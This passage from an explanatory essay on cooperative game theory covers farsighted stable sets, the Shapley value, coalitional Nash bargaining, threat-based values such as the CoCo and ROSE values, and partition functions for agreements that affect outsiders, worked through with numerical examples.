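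This makes no difference in the many games where agents can only break away from existing groups, any subset may do so, and outsiders don't affect what a coalition can get. If several coalitions want to leave a division, consider one of the smallest. If some of its members could gain by later deserting it, they would end up better off than under the new agreement, which they already preferred to the original division. They would therefore have wanted to leave the original division by themselves, so a smaller coalition would have wanted to leave, which contradicts our choice. So at least one of the threats is always credible, and Ray and Vohra show that farsighted agents would accept exactly the core divisions. In the surplus game at *a* = 0.8, for example, a pair that leaves the equal split can take 0.4 each, and neither partner can then gain by leaving alone.

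The conclusion changes if some groups would like to break away but lack the power to do so. Ray and Vohra illustrate this with a model of political coalitions by Acemoglu and colleagues (2008). Agents A, B and C have powers of 4, 5 and 6 and start as the ruling coalition. Any group with more than half of the ruling coalition's power can oust the others and rule by itself. The rulers divide a payoff of 1 in proportion to their power, and anyone ousted gets nothing.

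| Ruling coalition | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.40 | Any pair can oust the third agent |
| A and B | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0 | B can oust A |
| A and C | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | C can oust A |
| B and C | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 | C can oust B |

The total power is 15, so every pair has a majority, and both members of any pair would immediately gain by ousting the third. The grand coalition is therefore not in the core. But once a pair rules, its stronger member has a majority within the pair and can take the whole payoff by ousting the other. A would get nothing by joining B or C, and B would get nothing by joining C. The weaker member of each pair expects this, so no pair forms. C would like to rule alone from the start, but its power of 6 is not a majority of 15.

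A weaker member might still join if it cared little about the future. If B ousts A after one period, A gets 0.44 once and then nothing, instead of 0.27 in every period. Joining is worthwhile for A only if it values each period less than 0.4 times as much as the one before. In the other two pairs, the weaker member would have to be even more impatient.

Either of two small changes to the example would break up the grand coalition. If all three agents had a power of 5, neither member of a pair would have more than half of the pair's power, so neither could oust the other. A pair could then safely take 1/2 each instead of the 1/3 that each agent gets when all three rule. The grand coalition would also break up with powers of 4, 5 and 6 if the stronger member of a pair could bind itself not to oust the weaker one, because A would then accept an offer from B or C. The grand coalition survives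 in the original example partly because the agents can't make that promise, so an additional ability to commit would leave one of them with nothing.

### Looking further ahead

The weaker partner in a pair looks one step beyond the immediate gain. Harsanyi argued in 1974 that agents in cooperative games should look as far ahead as necessary, and Chwe developed the idea in 1994. A farsighted objection is a chain of moves in which each coalition that acts prefers the final outcome to the position from which it moves, even if the steps in between benefit no one.

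Looking ahead can make agents either more or less willing to leave an agreement. In an example that Ray and Vohra take from Xue, two agents start with 1 each. Agent 1 can move them to a position where both get 0, and agent 2 can then move them to one where both get 10. Agent 1 would never move if it looked only at the immediate result, and the original position belongs to both the core and the stable set. A farsighted agent 1 accepts the temporary loss because it expects agent 2 to make the second move, which benefits them both.

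Harsanyi used the same reasoning against von Neumann and Morgenstern. They allowed a stable set to contain a division that some coalition can overturn, on the grounds that another coalition would soon overturn the result. But the first coalition may want that second change, and may propose the first only to bring it about. To exclude such cases, Harsanyi kept the two conditions for a stable set but replaced immediate domination with farsighted domination.

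This turns out to allow some very strange outcomes. Take a game with four agents, in which any two of agents 1, 2 and 3 are worth 2, and those three together are worth 6. Agent 4 is a dummy player, meaning that it never adds anything to a coalition. One core division gives the first three agents 2 each and agent 4 nothing. Ray and Vohra show that, under Harsanyi's definition, the following chain leads away from it:

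| Who moves | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting division | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Agent 4 moves first because it will end up with 4 instead of 0. Agent 2 moves because it has 0 at that point and will end up with 1. Agents 1 and 2 both have 0 when they make the last move, and they can secure 1 each because a pair is worth 2. Similar chains lead to this final division from every other starting point, so it forms a stable set by itself. In this division, agent 4 gets two-thirds of the total even though it contributes nothing.

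The argument relies on the first two moves, in which a departing agent decides what others receive. When agent 4 leaves, it gives agent 1 all of the 6 that agents 1, 2 and 3 can produce, with no clear means of doing so. Agent 2 then leaves and gives everything to agent 4. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition also lets a departing coalition set everyone's payoffs, but this is harmless when only the coalition's own payoffs matter to its decision. Once agents look ahead, a coalition can use its control over outsiders' payoffs to manipulate what they do next.

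Ray and Vohra (2013), in *The Farsighted Stable Set*, describe how badly this distorts the theory. Béal and colleagues had proved in 2008 that if some coalition smaller than the full group has a positive worth, Harsanyi's stable sets always consist of a single division, and that this division never lies in the interior of the core, where every smaller coalition gets strictly more than its worth. For example, multiplying the three-agent surplus game at *a* = 0.5 by 6 gives a game where pairs are worth 3 and the full group is worth 6. The division 1, 1 and 4 is then stable, but 2, 2 and 2 is not, even though it gives every pair 4 and is about as safe as a division can be.

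### Restoring the outsiders' control

Ray and Vohra address this by letting each coalition control only its own payoffs. A move doesn't change the membership or payoffs of unrelated coalitions. For some results, they also assume that when a group loses a member, the remaining agents all gain, all lose or all stay the same. If the dummy player leaves under these rules, agents 1, 2 and 3 still have 6 to share, so they keep 2 each and the chain stops.

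With this change, every division in the interior of the core forms a farsighted stable set by itself, because a chain of moves leads to it from any other outcome. For example, suppose the agents in the surplus game at *a* = 0.5 are about to settle on 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Agent 3 can leave, which reduces what the other two can share from 1 to 0.5. If they take 0.25 each, all three agents now prefer the equal split and can agree on it. Lucas's game has no stable set of the original kind, but it does have a farsighted one, which consists of the division that gives 0.9 to each odd-numbered agent and 0.1 to each of the others.

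In the majority game, the revised theory again allows the three equal pair splits. Suppose agents 1 and 2 have 1/2 each, and agent 3 wants to reach the split where it and agent 1 have 1/2 each. Agent 1 would gain nothing and agent 2 would lose, so agent 3 has to start the chain alone. Its departure takes nothing away from the other two, who can still secure the whole amount, and neither has a reason to continue the chain.

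The theory can still be far too permissive. Suppose agent 1 can produce 1 with either agent 2 or agent 3, all three together also produce 1, and no other group can produce anything. The only division in the core gives everything to agent 1, because agents 2 and 3 will undercut each other until they get nothing. Ray and Vohra show that for any amount c strictly between 0 and 1, there is a farsighted stable set in which agent 1 always gets c and the others divide the rest in any way. This range includes almost every possible payoff for agent 1 but excludes the core payoff of 1. If agent 1 demands more than c, the other two can leave together, and nobody gets anything until all three agree to a division that gives agent 1 c again. If the others offer agent 1 less than c, it can leave with the same effect.

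If the three agents together produce 1.01 instead of 1, all of these stable sets disappear. The only ones left are the single divisions in the interior of the core, each of which gives agent 1 more than 0.99. It is hard to believe that adding 1 percent to the total would change real bargaining so much. I'd be wary of relying on either prediction when nobody knows the worths to within 1 percent.

### What would the next coalition actually do?

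A farsighted chain needs each coalition to gain from its move, but the coalition might gain even more from a different move. Suppose again that two agents start with 1 each and that agent 1 can move them to a position where both get 0. Agent 2 now has two ways to continue:

| | Agent 2's first option | Agent 2's other option | What a sensible agent 1 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 10 for agent 1, 10 for agent 2 | 0 for agent 1, 20 for agent 2 | Stays |
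| Version 2 | 10 for agent 1, 20 for agent 2 | 0 for agent 1, 10 for agent 2 | Moves |

The farsighted stable set excludes the starting position in both versions, because some chain leads from it to a payoff of 10 for agent 1. This is too optimistic in version 1, where agent 2 would take 20 and leave agent 1 with nothing. Chwe proposed a more cautious rule, the largest consistent set. It keeps a position if every move away from it could lead to a stable outcome that deters the agents who would make that move. It therefore keeps the starting position in both versions, which is too pessimistic in version 2. Ray and Vohra conclude that neither optimism nor pessimism can replace working out what agent 2 would choose.

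The problem extends beyond the agent who moves next. Ray and Vohra (2019) point out in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set* that another coalition might also intervene to impose the move it prefers. According to *Rational expectations and farsighted stability*, there are many farsighted theories partly because there is no obvious way to revise the classical one.

Sometimes there is no answer until we know who moves first. In another of Ray and Vohra's examples, three agents start with 1 each, and agent 1 can move them all to 0. Agents 2 and 3 can then jointly choose an outcome where agent 1 gets 10 and they get 5 each, or move to an intermediate position. From there, agent 2 wants an outcome where it gets 20 and agent 3 gets 10, while agent 3 wants the reverse. Agent 1 gets 0 in both. If a coin toss decides whether agent 2 or agent 3 moves first, each expects 15 on average, so they will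 choose the intermediate position over the certain 5. Agent 1 should then stay at the starting position and keep its 1.

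## How are gains shared when groups can make threats?

In the surplus game at *a* = 0.8, however the three agents divide the 1 they produce together, some pair could do better on its own, so the core is empty and can't be used to choose a division. An arbitrator still needs a number for each agent's share, as does an agent deciding whether to enter the game. Rules for calculating these numbers differ in what they treat as bargaining power, which may come from how much an agent adds to a group, its alternatives elsewhere, or its ability to hurt the others.

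### The Shapley value

Suppose the agents arrive in a random order and each is worth whatever it adds to those already present. An agent's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders. With n agents, the value of agent i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The first bracket is the probability that the members of S, and nobody else, arrive before i.

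In the surplus game, the first agent to arrive adds 0, the second adds 0.8 and the third adds 0.2. Each agent is equally likely to be in each position, so its value is (0 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 1/3. The worth of a pair, *a*, cancels out, so the value is 1/3 for any *a*.

As Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) recount in *Cooperative strategic games*, Shapley wanted a single payoff for each position in a game, where von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable sets offered many. In 1953 he proved that only one rule meets four conditions:

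- The payoffs add up to v(N).
- Two agents who would add the same amount to every coalition get the same payoff.
- An agent who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- If the agents play two unrelated games, each agent's payoff for the combination is the sum of its payoffs for the two games.

The last condition matters most because it lets us split a game into simpler ones. Suppose there are three side games, one for each pair, in which the pair earns 0.8 if both its members take part. The other conditions give each member 0.4, so an agent collects 0.8 from the two pairs it belongs to. If everyone takes part, the side games yield 2.4 in total, but the surplus game yields only 1. The difference is a loss of 1.4 that occurs only when all three agents are present, and they must share it equally. Each agent ends up with 0.8 − 1.4/3 = 1/3. Every game can be split into pieces like these,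 so the conditions allow only one division of the gains.

None of the Shapley value's conditions requires the division to be stable. Two agents who get 1/3 each have 2/3 between them, but could get 0.8 by leaving together. When the core is empty, every division gives some group a reason to leave, but the Shapley value can fall outside the core even when the core isn't empty. In Airiau's example, the only division in the core is 50, 40 and 30, but the Shapley value is 45, 40 and 35. A and B then get 85 between them, so they would rather leave and produce 90 together. In convex games, the Shapley value is always in the core because it is an average of divisions that are all in the core.

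The Shapley value is therefore better suited to an arbitrator whose decision everyone must accept than to agents who can still walk out.

### Threats to leave

Nash's bargaining solution extends easily to more than two agents as long as only individuals can refuse. In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025) let coalitions refuse too. They define a threat as a division that a coalition could obtain for itself by leaving. In an earlier version, *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, Ray and Vohra (2024) add that the word "threat" implies nothing about the payoffs of those left behind.

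Three of their conditions adapt Nash's requirements that the outcome be efficient, that options the agents didn't choose make no difference, and that the scale and zero point of an agent's payoffs be arbitrary. Removing unchosen options must leave the threats unchanged, and rescaling an agent's payoffs must also rescale its threats. A fourth requires that if a sequence of games approaches a limiting game and their solutions approach an outcome, that outcome be a solution of the limiting game.

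The remaining condition, the expansion axiom, is new. Suppose only two outcomes, x and y, are feasible, no coalition can block either, and the agents might choose x. Then it must be possible to multiply the agents' payoffs in both outcomes by factors greater than 1, without changing the threats, in such a way that the agents might still choose x.

Theorem 1 of the paper is that a solution meets all five conditions if and only if it maximises

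(x₁ − d₁)^γ₁ × (x₂ − d₂)^γ₂ × … × (xₙ − dₙ)^γₙ

over the outcomes that no coalition can block. Here xⱼ is agent j's payoff, dⱼ is its disagreement payoff, and the γs are positive weights for bargaining strength. If the solution must also treat agents alike in symmetric games where no coalition has a threat, the weights are equal.

In this formula, the agents subtract their disagreement payoffs before dividing the rest, but a coalition's threat only rules out some of the possible divisions. Suppose two agents have 0.4 to divide, and agent 1 receives 0.1 for as long as they fail to agree. Nash's rule gives 0.25 to agent 1 and 0.15 to agent 2. If agent 1 instead receives nothing during the negotiations but could leave them for a job that pays 0.1, each agent gets 0.2. Agent 1 would never give up 0.2 for a job worth 0.1, so the job offer makes no difference unless it pays more than 0.2. Binmore,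 Shaked and Sutton argued for treating individual outside options this way in 1989, and supported the idea with experiments. Vohra and Ray allow an individual's payoff to be subtracted if it comes from doing nothing, but only to rule out divisions if it comes from actively leaving. For coalitions of two or more, their conditions allow payoffs only to rule out divisions.

The expansion axiom excludes the alternative. In one example, three agents must choose between payoffs of (3, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 4), while agents 1 and 2 can threaten to leave and take either (6, 0) or (0, 6). A rule that credits each of these two with 1 for the threat subtracts 1 from each of their payoffs before multiplying. The products are then 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 and 1 × 1 × 4 = 4, so the options tie. If we double all the payoffs but keep the threat as it was, the products become 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 and 3 × 3 × 8 = 72, so the rule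 no longer allows (3, 3, 1). Every other way of enlarging the payoffs also rules out (3, 3, 1), which violates the axiom. If the rule subtracts nothing for the threat, rescaling multiplies both products by the same factor and doesn't change their order.

Vohra and Ray consider the axiom natural and weak. That is hard to judge, because few people have any intuition about what should happen when payoffs grow and threats don't.

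### Which threats would a coalition carry out?

Theorem 1 alone gives no answer at *a* = 0.8. If a pair can threaten any division of its 0.8, the outcomes that no coalition can block are exactly the core, which is empty. Vohra and Ray therefore require that a departing coalition divide its worth by the same rule as the full group. With equal weights, a pair in the surplus game can then threaten only to take 0.4 each.

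A division is now safe if at least one member of every pair gets at least 0.4, because that member gains nothing by leaving. So at least two of the three agents must get 0.4 or more. Among these divisions, the product of payoffs is largest when the agents get 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, in any order. The equal split has a larger product, but any pair would leave it.

| Worth of a pair | Shapley value | Coalitional Nash solution |
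|---|---|---|
| Up to 2/3 | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| 0.8 | 1/3 each | 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 |
| 1 | 1/3 each | 1/2, 1/2 and 0 |

When *a* is at most 2/3, the pairs' threats have no effect, because half of *a* is no more than an agent gets from the equal three-way split. When *a* is 1, the solution consists of the three equal pair splits, which are also von Neumann and Morgenstern's best-known stable set for the majority game. Like the stable set, the solution does not determine which agent gets the smallest share.

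All three agents cooperate at *a* = 0.8, and nothing is wasted, even though the core is empty. Vohra and Ray prove more generally that, with transferable utility and weights that don't change from one coalition to another, an efficient solution exists whenever the full group is worth at least as much as the separate coalitions it could split into. They also show that, with transferable utility, the agents need to guard only against the division each coalition would choose if it faced no internal threats, which is an equal split when the weights are equal.

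This makes it easy to construct a safe division. We find the coalition with the highest worth per member and pay each member that average. We repeat this with the remaining agents until everyone has a payment, and then hand out whatever is left. No coalition would leave, because whichever member was paid first would gain nothing from splitting the coalition's worth equally. The whole coalition was still available when that member was paid, so the coalition we picked had an average at least as high. In the surplus game, this procedure pays two agents 0.4 each and the third 0, and then gives the third the remaining 0.2.

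The result depends on preventing coalitions from making unequal offers. Suppose agents 1 and 2 have 0.4 each and agent 3 has 0.2. Agent 3 could suggest to agent 1 that they leave together, with 0.5 for agent 1 and 0.3 for itself, so that both gain. Vohra and Ray exclude this offer because the pair would split its worth equally once it had formed. But if agent 3 can sign a contract for the unequal split before they leave, agent 1 has no reason to refuse, and the three agents again have no stable agreement. They can reach one here only because they can't commit to an unequal split in advance. Similarly, the ruling coalition of A, B and C survived because a stronger partner couldn't promise not to oust a weaker one.

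The same assumption can matter even when the core is not empty. In another of Vohra and Ray's games, agents 1 and 2 are worth 0.8 together, all three are worth 1, and every other coalition is worth 0. The core gives agent 3 at most 0.2, which is all it adds. But agents 1 and 2 can threaten only an equal split, so it is enough for one of them to have 0.4:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
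| **Shapley value** | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.067 |
| **Coalitional Nash solution** | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

(Agents 1 and 2 could also swap places in the lower row.) Agent 2 accepts 0.3, although it and agent 1 could leave with 0.8 between them, because it can't offer agent 1 more than 0.4 to leave with it. It would be strange for two self-interested agents who can make binding agreements to behave this way.

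It makes more sense if the agents share a norm of equality. Vohra and Ray connect the solution to what they call a pragmatic ethic, which makes payoffs as equal as possible without causing any coalition to leave. With equal weights and transferable utility, every coalitional Nash solution is also an egalitarian solution as Dutta and Ray defined it in 1989. In that theory, too, a coalition that leaves must still follow the norm of the group it left.

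### Threats to do harm

A coalition that leaves deprives the others of its help. Some agents can also damage the others directly, and Nash's 1953 article on two-person games allowed for this. Each agent names a threat that it will carry out if negotiations fail. The agents then choose whatever maximises their total payoff and split the gain over the threatened outcome equally. If the threats would leave them with π₁ and π₂, and the largest total available is s, agent 1 gets

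π₁ + ½(s − π₁ − π₂) = ½s + ½(π₁ − π₂).

Agent 2 gets ½s − ½(π₁ − π₂). Only the difference between the threatened payoffs matters, so agent 1 picks the threat that makes it as large as possible, and agent 2 picks the one that makes it as small as possible. The choice of threats is therefore a zero-sum game. If δ is the difference when both play optimally, agent 1 gets ½(s + δ) and agent 2 gets ½(s − δ).

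Suppose two agents each hold 1 unit, and agent 1 can destroy agent 2's unit without losing any of its own. The total is highest, at 2, if agent 1 does nothing. If agent 1 carried out its threat, it would have 1 and agent 2 would have 0, so δ = 1. Agent 1 therefore gets 1.5 and agent 2 gets 0.5, so agent 2 gives up half of what it could have lost. If each agent could destroy the other's unit, the threats would cancel and each would keep 1.

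Kalai and Kalai (2013) independently found the same formula and called it the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. The name comes from splitting any two-agent game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. If an outcome gives one agent a payoff of A and the other a payoff of B, we can write A as (A + B)/2 + (A − B)/2, and B as (A + B)/2 − (A − B)/2. The agents have identical interests in the first term and opposite interests in the second. They cooperate fully over the first and use the second only to decide who pays whom.

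The threat is often just competition. Suppose Alice and Bob can each sell hot dogs at a beach or an airport. Alone at the beach, Alice would earn 200 and Bob 100. Alone at the airport, they would earn half as much. If they choose the same place, each earns half of what they would earn there alone. Their highest combined earnings are 250, with Alice at the beach and Bob at the airport. If they competed, both would go to the beach, where Alice would earn 100 and Bob 50, so δ is 50. Alice should end up with 150 and Bob with 100, so she pays him 50 to stay at the airport.

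### Threats that cost the threatener

Kohlberg and Neyman use a small game to show why threats need this treatment. Each cell lists agent 1's payoff first.

| | Agent 2 chooses left | Agent 2 chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses up** | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| **Agent 1 chooses down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the agents can't make agreements, agent 1 chooses up, which is always better for it, and they get 1 and 5. But by threatening to choose down, which would hurt both of them, agent 1 can make sure that it is no worse off than agent 2. The difference δ is therefore 0. Since the best total is 6, each gets 3, with agent 2 transferring 2 to agent 1 in return for choosing up.

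Now suppose agent 1 gets −1 instead of 0 when it chooses down and agent 2 chooses left. Carrying out the threat hurts agent 1 more, so δ falls to −1. Agent 1 then gets 2.5 and agent 2 gets 3.5.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's older approach doesn't reflect this change, because it takes a coalition's worth to be the total it can guarantee whatever the others do. In both versions of the game, agent 1 can guarantee 1 and agent 2 can guarantee 0, so the Shapley value is 3.5 for agent 1 and 2.5 for agent 2. But agent 1 guarantees its own 1 by choosing up and holds agent 2 to 0 by choosing down, and it can't do both at once. Shapley noted in 1953 that such worths don't distinguish between threats that hurt only the target and threats that hurt both sides.

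### The value with many agents

Harsanyi extended Nash's idea to any number of agents in 1963. Myerson (1978), in *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games*, gave a related construction in which every group chooses a joint threat and a fixed rule turns the threats into a settlement. Kohlberg and Neyman supplied a much simpler formula. For each coalition S, imagine that its members act as one and everyone else acts as one against them. Let δ(S) be the largest lead in total payoff that S can guarantee over the others. The lead of the others is then −δ(S), and δ(N) is the largest total that all the agents can produce. If δᵢ,ₖ is the average of δ(S) over all coalitions of k agents that include i, the value of agent i is

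(δᵢ,₁ + δᵢ,₂ + … + δᵢ,ₙ) / n.

With two agents, this is ½(δ + s) for agent 1, as before. With three agents, suppose each holds 1 and agent 1 can destroy what either or both of the others hold. Alone, agent 1 can guarantee a lead of 1 by destroying everything the others have. With one partner it can guarantee a lead of 2, and all three together have 3, so its value is (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2. Alone, agent 2 trails the other two by 2. In a pair, it leads by 2 if its partner is agent 1 and trails by 1 if its partner is agent 3, for an average of 0.5. Its value is therefore (−2 + 0.5 + 3)/3 = 0.5, and so is agent 3's, which means agent 1 has extracted 0.5 from each of them.

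Kohlberg and Neyman show that this is the only rule that meets versions of Shapley's four conditions and one more, which they call balanced threats. Under this extra condition, every agent's value is 0 if no coalition can guarantee itself a lead over the rest and the agents can produce nothing in total. Their earlier article, *Games of Threats* (2018), shows that Shapley's reasoning still works when a coalition's number measures its lead over the rest.

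In the surplus game, agents can harm each other only by leaving. If each coalition keeps its worth whatever the others do, a single agent gets 0.8 less than the other two combined, a pair gets 0.8 more than the remaining agent, and the full group gets 1. Each agent's value is (−0.8 + 0.8 + 1)/3 = 1/3, the same as its Shapley value. Pairs could still do better by leaving, so this rule doesn't solve the stability problem either.

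The rule does give a new result for the public-good game. An agent who commits to stay out can get 1.2 if the other two keep contributing. But each contribution from the pair raises their total by 0.2 and the outsider's payoff by 0.6. This reduces their lead by 0.4, so they would contribute nothing in the imaginary contest. Every coalition smaller than the full group therefore has a lead of 0, and each agent's value is a third of 2.4, or 0.8. Free riding earns no reward here because the rule assumes that the others would rather give up their own gains than let an outsider gain more.

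### Does this reward inventing worse threats?

Such a rule is tolerable for the hot dog sellers, but Diffractor argues in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that it becomes ugly when agents can do worse things than compete. Suppose one of two agents gains the ability to do something that it is indifferent to doing, but that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid. The CoCo value then transfers $500 to the first agent, even if the threat is never carried out. Everyone who expects to bargain under this rule therefore has a reason to invent new ways of hurting others.

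A set of plausible conditions leads to the CoCo value, so avoiding that value means rejecting at least one of the conditions. Diffractor rejects the condition that an agent should never lose by gaining extra actions. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent gets out of the way. If this driver gains a wheel, the opponent can start demanding that the driver swerve some of the time.

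Suppose agent 1 could do nothing except destroy agent 2's payoff of 1. Agent 2 would then gladly accept 0.5 and let agent 1 have 1.5. If extra actions can never hurt an agent, agent 1 must still get at least 1.5 when it is also free to do nothing. A similar argument guarantees agent 2 at least 0.5, so the split must be 1.5 to 0.5. Diffractor objects that although we might pay a good deal to someone who would otherwise harm us through no fault of their own, that doesn't commit us to paying someone who could simply refrain.

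Diffractor first suggests replacing the threats with a fallback that each agent would want to follow if negotiations failed. The fallback should be a correlated equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate through a shared random signal and none can gain by ignoring it. The agents then split equally whatever they gain over the fallback. Diffractor acknowledges two problems with this. A game usually has many such equilibria, and with more than two agents, a coalition's fallback depends on whether the outsiders act together or separately.

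A small change in payoffs can also change the rule's outcome abruptly. If two agents each have 1, and agent 1 would lose 0.01 by destroying what agent 2 has, agent 1 wouldn't do it and both keep 1. But if agent 1 would gain 0.01, it would do it unless they reached an agreement, so agent 2 has to give agent 1 about half of what it has to prevent it.

Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value (for "random-order surplus extraction"), avoids the jump. If agent 1 moves first, it commits to an action and offers agent 2 just enough to choose the reply that maximizes their total. Agent 2 then ends up with as much as its best selfish reply would have given it. Let E₁ be the most that agent 1 can keep this way, and let E₂ be the most that agent 2 can keep when it moves first. The ROSE value gives agent 1 ½s + ½(E₁ − E₂) and agent 2 the rest.

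In the destruction example, the total is 2 and agent 2 could get 1 by itself, so agent 1 can keep 1 by doing nothing. If agent 1 destroys agent 2's 1, the total falls to 1 and the amount agent 2 could get by itself falls to 0, so agent 1 can still keep only 1. E₂ is also 1, and agent 1 gains nothing from the threat.

| Effect on agent 1 of destroying agent 2's 1 | CoCo value | Equal split from an equilibrium fallback | ROSE value |
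|---|---|---|---|
| Costs it 0.01 | 1.495, 0.505 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Gains it 0.01 | 1.505, 0.495 | 1.505, 0.495 | 1.01, 0.99 |

Under the ROSE value, an agent that really would profit from doing harm gets compensation for giving up the profit, and no more.

This protection covers only harm that the victim can't avoid by its own choice of action. Suppose agent 2 can hand its 1 to agent 1, and agent 1 can commit to an action that destroys the 1 only if agent 2 keeps it. Agent 2 now gets 0 whatever it does, so agent 1 can have the whole 2 when it moves first. E₁ rises to 2 while E₂ stays at 1, and the ROSE value gives them 1.5 and 0.5, the same as the CoCo value. The two values differ only if agent 1 makes the threat more severe. If agent 2 would lose 1,000 instead of 1 by refusing, the CoCo value gives agent 1 the full 2, but the ROSE value still gives it 1.5. Diffractor concedes that the ROSE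 value resists threats but isn't immune to them. This gap in protection is large, because an ordinary robber's threat is conditional in the same way.

Extending the idea to more agents by applying Shapley's formula to the two-agent version can give an agent less than it could secure alone. Diffractor's example is an agent that loses 1 if it refrains from blowing up a house full of people. Hardly any coalition gains from recruiting this agent, because the coalition would take on that loss. The formula therefore gives the agent close to −1, even though it could get 0 by blowing up the house. To fix this, Diffractor puts all the agents in a random order of commitment and averages over the orders, which guarantees each agent at least what it can secure alone.

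### Is threat power part of the game?

Some readers of these posts thought Diffractor was trying to solve the wrong problem. One of them defended threats using updateless and functional decision theory. Under these theories, an agent should choose the policy that works out best overall, even if it requires an act that looks bad by the time it has to be carried out. An agent in Chicken can adopt a policy of driving straight on if there is no agreement, and it should do so if the policy gets it a better agreement. On this view, the threats behind the CoCo value are not absurd, even though nobody would want to carry them out after negotiations fail.

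The same commenter pointed out that an equilibrium fallback gives agents a reason to change their preferences before they bargain. In the extreme case shown in the table above, agent 1 could raise its payoff from 1 to 1.505 by coming to enjoy destruction slightly. The commenter didn't think this was a very strong argument, because agents may have reasons to misrepresent or alter their preferences under the CoCo value too.

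Another commenter saw no real problem with rewarding threats. The commenter argued that people who care about others already count harm to them in their own payoffs, and that much of morality consists of agreements reached through earlier bargaining. On this view, imagining every possible threat feels ugly because it means imagining that all these agreements have dissolved, but that feeling doesn't show that the theory is wrong about how people would bargain without those agreements.

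A more practical suggestion, from a commenter, was to base the disagreement payoffs on what happens when negotiations break down. When negotiations succeed, no one observes the conflict they prevented, so the commenter proposed assuming that agreement sometimes fails and using the observed results of those failures.

Much of this disagreement is about what the value is for. Kohlberg and Neyman present theirs as an assessment of what a position in a game is worth, given everything the players could do to one another. They use it, for example, to estimate the economic value of an official's power to grant building permits. An official who can block a project may well be able to extract a bribe, and it is useful to know how large the bribe would be, even if no one approves of it. Diffractor asks which rule agents should adopt when their choice of rule affects which weapons others will build.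 The CoCo value could accurately assess what a position is worth and still be a disastrous rule for agents to adopt.

The victim of a threat can also commit to a policy. If agent 1 can adopt a policy of destroying agent 2's payoff of 1 unless it gets 0.5, agent 2 can adopt a policy of never giving in to threats. If agent 1 learns of agent 2's policy before choosing its own, it gains nothing by making the threat. If both have already committed, agent 1 destroys the payoff and neither agent gets any of it.

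## What if an agreement helps or harms those outside it?

When firms form a cartel and cut production, the price rises for firms outside the cartel too. When firms pool their research, their rivals become less likely to win the patent. In both cases, an outsider's payoff depends on an agreement it did not sign, and the signatories' payoff depends on whether the outsiders sign agreements of their own.

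The core and the Shapley value start from a list that gives each coalition a single worth. Such a list cannot describe agreements that help or harm outsiders. Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, suggests that the habit of using such lists may be the main reason other economists neglect cooperative game theory.

### A worth for every coalition structure

The usual remedy is a partition function, which Thrall and Lucas introduced in 1963. A coalition structure divides all the agents into separate coalitions, and a partition function gives a coalition a worth for each structure it can belong to. *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (Chan, 2024) treats the characteristic function as the special case in which a coalition's worth is the same in every structure. This holds in the surplus game but not in the public-good game.

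To calculate these worths, we treat each coalition in a structure as one player that maximises its members' total payoff, and find the Nash equilibrium between these players. We repeat this for every other structure. If any structure has several equilibria with different payoffs, the worths are not well defined.

Take three firms that sell the same product and have no costs. Each chooses how much to sell, and the price is 1 minus their total output. Suppose the firms have formed k coalitions. If every other coalition sells q, a coalition that sells x earns

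x × (1 − x − (k − 1)q),

which is largest when x = (1 − (k − 1)q)/2. In equilibrium all the coalitions sell the same amount, so x = q = 1/(k + 1). The price is then also 1/(k + 1), and each coalition earns 1/(k + 1)².

| Coalition structure | Profit of each coalition | Profit of each firm | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Two together, one alone | 1/9 | 1/18 for each partner, 1/9 for the other firm | 2/9 |
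| All separate | 1/16 | 1/16 | 3/16 |

The table assumes that partners share equally. A coalition's profit depends on the number of coalitions, not on its own size. Two firms therefore lose by joining forces against the third, since they earn 1/9 together instead of 2/16. They cut their joint output from 1/2 to 1/3 to raise the price, but the third firm responds by expanding its output from 1/4 to 1/3. The full cartel avoids this problem because no outside firm is left to expand.

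### Forecasting what the others will do

Suppose the three firms are about to sign a cartel agreement that gives each of them 1/12. A firm that leaves earns 1/9 if the other two stay together, but only 1/16 if they split up. It should leave in the first case and stay in the second, so it has to predict what the other two would do before it can decide.

Ray points out that any group thinking of leaving has to forecast whether its own members will later desert it and how everyone else will regroup. With externalities, how the others regroup determines whether leaving is worthwhile, whereas otherwise the group can ignore this because it doesn't affect its payoff.

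In this case, a firm considering leaving the cartel can work out what the other two would do. They would have 1/9 between them, so at least one would get no more than 1/18. That firm could earn 1/16 by leaving too, and would do so. The first firm to leave would then also earn 1/16, which is less than the 1/12 it gave up, so the full cartel holds together.

### Four assumptions about outsiders

Much of the literature avoids the forecast by assuming a fixed response from the outsiders. This turns the partition function back into a list with one worth per coalition. Four assumptions are common:

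- **Alpha:** a coalition is worth what it can guarantee itself whatever the outsiders do.
- **Beta:** a coalition is worth the least that the outsiders can hold it to if it sees their actions before choosing its own.
- **Gamma:** the outsiders split into individuals, and each pursues its own interest.
- **Delta:** the outsiders form a single coalition and pursue their joint interest.

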